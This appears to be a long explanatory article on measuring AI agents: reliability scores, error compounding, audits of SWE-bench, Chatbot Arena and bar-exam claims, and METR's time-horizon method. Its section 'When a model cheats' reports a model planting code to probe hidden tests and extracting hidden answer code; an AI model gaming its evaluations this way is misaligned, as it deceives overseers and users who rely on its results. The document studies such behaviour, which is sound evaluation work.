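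Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- *Robustness* is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail at random, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success.
- *Safety* combines how often an agent breaks rules such as checking a caller's identity with how much harm could follow.

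The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools but were still sensitive to reworded requests, which is odd because rewording seems easier to handle. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracy scores from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87.

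Some of this lag may be an artifact of how the score works. For outcomes, consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, while one that is right half the time across all tasks scores 0.55. A model that improves from very low to middling accuracy will therefore tend to look less consistent. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, which left it little room to rise.

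The predictability measure has the opposite bias. An agent that always states complete confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so some of the rise in this score may just reflect higher accuracy.

The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87, so the verdict of very little progress seems slightly harsh. But recent models aren't uniformly better. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Small differences between models mean little, because one of the two tests has 26 tasks and each test used a single harness.

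Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. They agree that this is true of a model that is always right, and the telecom scores show that models come close to that on some tests. On harder work, two models with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways.

### More tools and more steps

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from 2024 for connecting models to outside software. Several benchmarks use real MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools, and exposes agents to the rate limits and temporary errors that simulated tools tend to leave out. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that GPT-5, at its high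 reasoning setting, completed 44.16% of tasks on MCP-Universe, an earlier benchmark with 11 real servers. The paper attributes the failures to ambiguous tool descriptions and the number of tools to choose from.

Even these tests are easier than using typical published servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that most published servers can't simply be started and used. In the largest collection, 37,288 of 64,611 servers could be tested after automated repairs.

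Success rates on real servers don't measure how much harder the work gets as tools are added, because the tasks differ too. Shi and colleagues came closer to measuring this by holding the banking tasks fixed. When they gave the agents exactly the documents needed, including those that described the hidden tools, the average score across models was 32.2%. When the agents had to find the documents with terminal commands, it was 19.2%. When the whole collection of about 195,000 tokens went into the context window, the best score was about 12%. Having to find the right tools and rules therefore lowered the average score by 13 points, but about two thirds of runs failed even when the agents were given the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with the documents supplied, at 39.7% in a single run and 26.8% on pass^4.

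*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* still provides the clearest evidence on how the number of steps affects success. It found that each doubling in the length of a chain of dependent steps cut the odds of success by about a third.

### Do errors multiply?

According to a well-known argument, long jobs are hopeless for agents because errors compound. If a job has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless run is p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of a flawless run is at least 80% only for jobs of up to 22 steps, and it falls below 50% at 69 steps.

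The arithmetic is correct, but the formula counts any run with an error as a failure, and an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), between 39% and 44% of the successful runs on 36 terminal tasks contained an error that the agent noticed and fixed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a better model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 3% and b = 5%, the chance of being clean after 100 steps is about 5% with no repair, 36% with r = 10%, and 73% with r = 50%. Raising the repair rate can thus matter more than modestly lowering the error rate.

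Agents repair their errors much more often when something alerts them. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), agents eventually recovered from almost every setback that the game reported, such as a rejected building site, though often after a lot of trial and error. They were much worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied office workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications, where most failures began with a bad decision rather than a mis-click. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step. The researchers then restarted agents from the middle of their own failed runs without telling them anything was wrong. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, recovered in 12% of cases. General ability helped surprisingly little. The gap between models was 48.8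 points in success from a clean start, but only 2.8 points in how often they noticed the error.

Fixing only some errors may not help much either. Among 727 runs with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. Agents are probably more likely both to fix their errors and to complete the task when the task is easy, so these figures overstate the effect of fixing errors.

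It is unclear whether better models will correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. This may be because a strong model makes fewer errors but more deep-seated ones, which it is bad at correcting without help. The experiment used old models and gave them no outside feedback, so it is weak evidence about current agents that can run a test or query a database.

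*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long runs fail because agents rarely catch an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. If that is right, firms can reduce these failures without waiting for a better model. For example, if a shop's software rejects a second return on the same order, the agent gets an error message and a chance to recover. If the rule exists only in a policy document, the agent may finish the job, report success and leave the customer to discover the problem.

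## Audits of benchmark scores

A benchmark score can be the same on every run and still be misleading. The model may have seen the answers in training, the grader may be wrong, or the developer may have published only its best result. Auditors check for these problems by reviewing the tasks, the graded answers and unpublished results. They have probably examined coding tests most closely, because an engineer can read a rejected answer and judge whether it should have failed.

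### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. The project's developers have already dealt with each one. A program grades the model's change by running tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

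The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject other good fixes. For example, one reported problem was that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to keep ignoring it and to warn users instead. A model that made the setting work would fail the test, because passing requires the exact wording of the warning, which the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

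OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI removed any that at least one of the three considered seriously flawed, which eliminated 68.3% of them. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented 500 of the remaining problems as a new benchmark. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the faulty problems had led the original benchmark to understate the models' abilities.

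SWE-bench Verified became the standard headline score for coding. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the problem didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem hadn't asked for.

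The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%, and models at 80.9% would have had almost no room left to improve.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 points of its score. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem never mentioned. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so its training data evidently included information about the real change.

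To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a fix. This proves that the models had seen some of the answers but doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figure. The effect may be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding tests, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Common problems may also be easier, which would account for part of those gaps.

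In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. Whatever the motive, anyone can check the evidence by comparing the model answers OpenAI published with the original fixes. Ganhotra makes the more serious complaint that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the sound problems.

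OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Ganhotra dates the withdrawal to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

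If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a score. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have earned at least 10 points from broken tasks. It might have remembered the original fix, guessed what an unfair test required, or passed a test that was too lenient. For 9.4% of all the tasks, a lenient test was the fault the engineers picked most often. Since some faults lower scores and others raise them, no fixed correction will turn the published score into the true one.

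### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Code can pass a sound test and still not be good enough to use. It may be hard to read or break something the tests don't cover, and an agent can also pass by cheating. In open-source projects, *maintainers* read each proposed change, or *patch*, and decide whether to merge it.

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and gave them 296 AI-written patches covering 95 problems. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. It assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A side check supported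 this assumption, since maintainers would have merged a failed patch for only one of 27 problems.

Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a score of 100% means the model's patches were accepted as often as the human ones. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

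Before this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 34.9 points higher than their acceptance rates. Afterwards, the gap was 24.2 points. The averages themselves follow from these two gaps:

| Average over the five models | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | about 57.6% |
| Maintainers would merge it | about 22.7% |
| The same, divided by 0.68 | about 33.4% |

Maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as "roughly half".

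The size of the gap is uncertain because 47 patches is a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch before it is merged. METR therefore says that it hasn't found a basic limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which an agent could probably correct if someone pointed them out. Others were more serious, because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code. METR was lenient in one respect, because it told the maintainers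 to overlook missing tests, even though projects usually require tests.

METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If this difference is real, forecasters who rely on test scores would overestimate the speed of progress as well as its level. But the evidence is weak, and METR calls the result only suggestive. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

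Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. For each task, the maintainer lists the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and a patch with any of these faults scores zero. Other patches earn a weighted score on the remaining criteria, such as readability. Programs check most of what can be checked mechanically. For example, they run the agent's own tests on the old code, where the tests should fail if they detect the problem. A language model judges style and design.

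One task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split in two. The maintainer's criteria rule this out, so the patch scored zero. Opus 4.8 still had the best results in June, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

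Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks and more grounds for refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of patches that a maintainer would merge is probably higher than these scores, because a patch can be good enough to merge without earning full marks. Another maintainer of the same project might also list different grounds for refusal, since METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them.

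### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. Developers often advertise their models' ranks on the site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

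Each rating contains some random error, so the highest of several ratings is likely to be partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. With errors of that size, a developer that submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best one to be rated about 20 points too high.

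Real versions differ from one another, so the gain from choosing among them is larger. The paper gives two conflicting figures for this gain in the team's simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. Part of the gain is genuine, because the chosen version is better at pleasing Arena voters, and users benefit if the developer releases it.

Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1,417 on the Arena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta didn't release. The downloadable version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the first entry was a customised model.

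Developers can also train models for the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data was of limited use on other tasks. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

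The paper discloses that several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. The Arena's operators replied that any developer may submit more models, so it isn't unfair if some submit more than others. That reply addresses fairness between developers, but readers of the leaderboard still see a winning score without knowing how many lower scores the developer withheld.

### The choice of comparison group

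A correct score can mislead if it is paired with a badly chosen comparison. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in most of the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News reports widely repeated the claim.

In a re-analysis published in 2024, the researcher Eric Martínez traced the percentile to February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have failed it the previous July, and they score lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated where GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 would fall among other groups:

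| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not estimated |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the most relevant for comparing the model with practising lawyers, since everyone in that group qualified for a licence. The essays are also closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score, because trained bar examiners had not marked the essays.

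### How much real work the benchmarks sample

Even a sound, fairly reported score covers only the kind of work that someone chose to test. Several groups have measured what benchmarks leave out by matching their tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities in each occupation.

Agent benchmarks lean heavily towards programming, as Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They used a language model to match examples from 43 benchmarks to occupations, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches. Most of the benchmark effort went into computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. According to a summary of the study, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, that field has 8,622 examples for 5.2 million workers, while office and administrative support has 3,186 for 18.2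 million, so computing has more than nine times as many examples per worker.

Benchmarks neglect many jobs that are done largely on computers, so the neglect can't be explained by physical work that would require robots. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work as digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. They suggest that benchmark designers favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Such tasks are also convenient for training models, so models may well do worse on work that benchmarks neglect, though the study didn't measure this.

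Estimates of total coverage vary widely with the definition. Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks cover 35 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped 452 benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24. The rest were physical and managerial activities. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses narrower tasks and counts only 29 benchmarks, all of them public, designed for agents and not yet close to their maximum scores. They cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%), and reach 29 of 36 computing occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor makes benchmarks, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but its definition is closer to what a buyer would mean by coverage.

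The broad definitions can be very loose. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* counts 21 benchmarks as covering "assisting and caring for others", including several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It counts two for "developing objectives and strategies", including the bar exam. A model can know a lot about nursing or law without being able to look after a patient or plan a company's strategy.

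These studies can't be used to discount AI capabilities in untested work, because that work has no benchmark scores to adjust. A forecaster who applies coding scores to the whole economy has to assume that progress in other kinds of work is similar, and most benchmarks can't test that assumption.

### How well scores rank models

Defenders of benchmarks accept many of these faults but argue that scores still put models in the right order. All the models face the same questions, so a flaw in the test should affect them about equally. Image recognition provides good evidence for this. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, the field's main test, following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one.

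The two versions of FrontierCode give a similar picture for coding. Cognition published scores on both for eight models:

| Model | Score and rank on 1.1 | Score and rank on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
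| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

The top two models kept their places and the bottom two swapped. Only SWE-2, Cognition's own model, moved far, dropping from third to sixth. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, so a buyer who relied on the older version would have picked the same winner but badly underestimated its lead. The comparison is also a fairly easy test of the defence, because the same company built both versions using much the same method.

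METR's study is a harder test because it compares automated test results with maintainers' judgments. METR used each to estimate the models' time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on both measures, with 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models on the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last with the maintainers, at 2 minutes, largely because its code was less tidy. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the exact order in the middle means little. Even so, a model's rank can fall when the standard changes from working code to code that a project would accept.

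The audits therefore support using scores to tell strong models from weak ones on similar work, but they give much less support for ranking models with similar scores. On Chatbot Arena, two copies of one model ended up five places apart. On SWE-bench Verified, 16% of the problems were faulty at a time when six months of progress amounted to 6 points, so a model could have gained a few places by guessing what unfair tests required. Contamination also makes rankings less reliable, because it affects models equally only if they have all seen the same answers. OpenAI's audit established that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had each seen some of the answers, but not which had seen the most.

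## Timed task suites: how long a job an agent can finish

An agent could score 80% on a coding test made up of repairs that take an engineer ten minutes and still fail at nearly everything that takes a week. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon to account for task length. METR, where most of the paper's team worked, has applied the method to new models ever since.

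### From human timings to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and a program checks whether the result passes. Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

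People do the tasks first, and their times set each task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed a task, METR uses an expert's estimate.

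The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is the slope, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

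$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is $h$. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, and the horizon is shorter than $h$ by a factor that depends on the slope.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. These two figures are enough to recover the slope:

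$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)} = \frac{1.386}{1.701} \approx 0.81$$

With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would finish about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It also gives a horizon for any success rate a user might need:

| Success rate needed | GPT-5's horizon | Share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
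| 50% | 137 minutes | 100% |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 18% |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | 7% |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | 3% |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | 0.4% |

A buyer who needs an 80% success rate should therefore divide GPT-5's headline horizon by about 5.5. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for earlier models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

The table's 99% horizon of 30 seconds is unreliable, even though the arithmetic is right, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the success rates used to work out its slope. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

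The shape of the curve is also an assumption. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes shallower. Errors on easy tasks have a similar effect. When METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

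Agents sometimes fail trivial tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as misreading an instruction. If an agent did this in 2% of runs, it would have no 99% horizon, however short the tasks. Other reasonable curves also give different 99% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each successive minute of a task. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, that model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, four times the figure in the table.

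Task length may not predict difficulty well for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 26 models, and it predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curve did. Tasks became steadily harder for the models as the time humans needed increased, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty was nearly flat. The task length at which GPT-5 is estimated to succeed 80% of the time lies in this range, so giving it five-minute tasks instead of 25-minute ones might have raised its success rate much less than the table implies.

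GPT-5's results on a given two-hour job tended to be more consistent from one attempt to the next than the 50% horizon suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Wide intervals and a steadier trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. The trend is clearer than the individual estimates behind it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) cautions that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at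 METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses.

METR computes these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and refitting the curve, so they are wide when a few tasks determine the result. *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data.

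A check by METR suggests that the concern about small numbers is right even if nobody cheated. When METR dropped the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores were legitimate because the model is generally good at that type of task. A few more or fewer tasks of one type can move a headline horizon by several hours.

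The human timings add another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to error. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

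A reanalysis published on 29 November 2026 tested how much the timings matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The horizons proved fragile:

- Confidence intervals widened by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

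But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast horizons grow.

Errors that grow with task length are more troublesome. Suppose the horizon appears to have doubled three times in a year, but the latest estimate is 30% too high and the one from a year earlier is right. The horizon would then have doubled only about 2.6 times, and the doubling time would be about 4.6 months instead of 4. Over six years, the same error would hardly change the doubling time. METR may have assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, a bias of this kind that the reanalysis couldn't test for. These engineers' fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so recent progress would be faster than METR's figures indicate.

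Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they argue that some of the doublings in the historical record were much easier than others. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Critics also disagree about whether the 80% horizons are too long or too short. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This seems overstated, because METR fits its curve to results from all the tasks at each length, hard and easy, so the variation already makes the curve shallower. When METR tried other curves, including a simple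 rolling average, most of them lengthened the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to 100%. The other curves tended to shorten the 50% horizons, by up to 35%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to using a fixed success rate. Because skilled people also fail long tasks, it proposes comparing a model's success rate with theirs at each task length. If professionals finished only 60% of eight-hour tasks, a model that finished half would nearly match them, but METR's method would just give it an eight-hour horizon. However, METR's contractors may have given up on tasks that an employee with a deadline would have finished, so METR treats their success rates cautiously. The comparison with people is useful for deciding whether to replace a contractor, but someone who needs a job done correctly still has to know the model's absolute success rate.

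### When a model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different horizons from the same runs. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, though it believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat.

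| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that amounts to a year and a half of progress.

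None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work that nobody could use, since a program that passes only because its author saw the tests will fail once customers depend on it. A buyer should therefore use the lowest figure, but a regulator worried about dangerous abilities has more reason to think that figure is too low.

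METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgment is sensible, but it uses the trend to interpret a measurement that was meant to help test the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

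### Tidy tasks and work that needs judgment

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues found much lower success rates on the messier tasks in their own suite. In METR's study with open-source maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter when the maintainers judged its work than when automated tests did.

The human timings overstate how long the tasks would take many employees, because METR's contractors come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. A firm estimating how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over should allow for this difference as well as for the agent's success rate.

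METR accepts these limits but says it has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, with very different horizons. That supports using its figures to study the rate of progress, but it doesn't give a horizon for any particular job. Company data on delegated work suggest a far larger gap at high success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts this gap at 33-fold for OpenAI.

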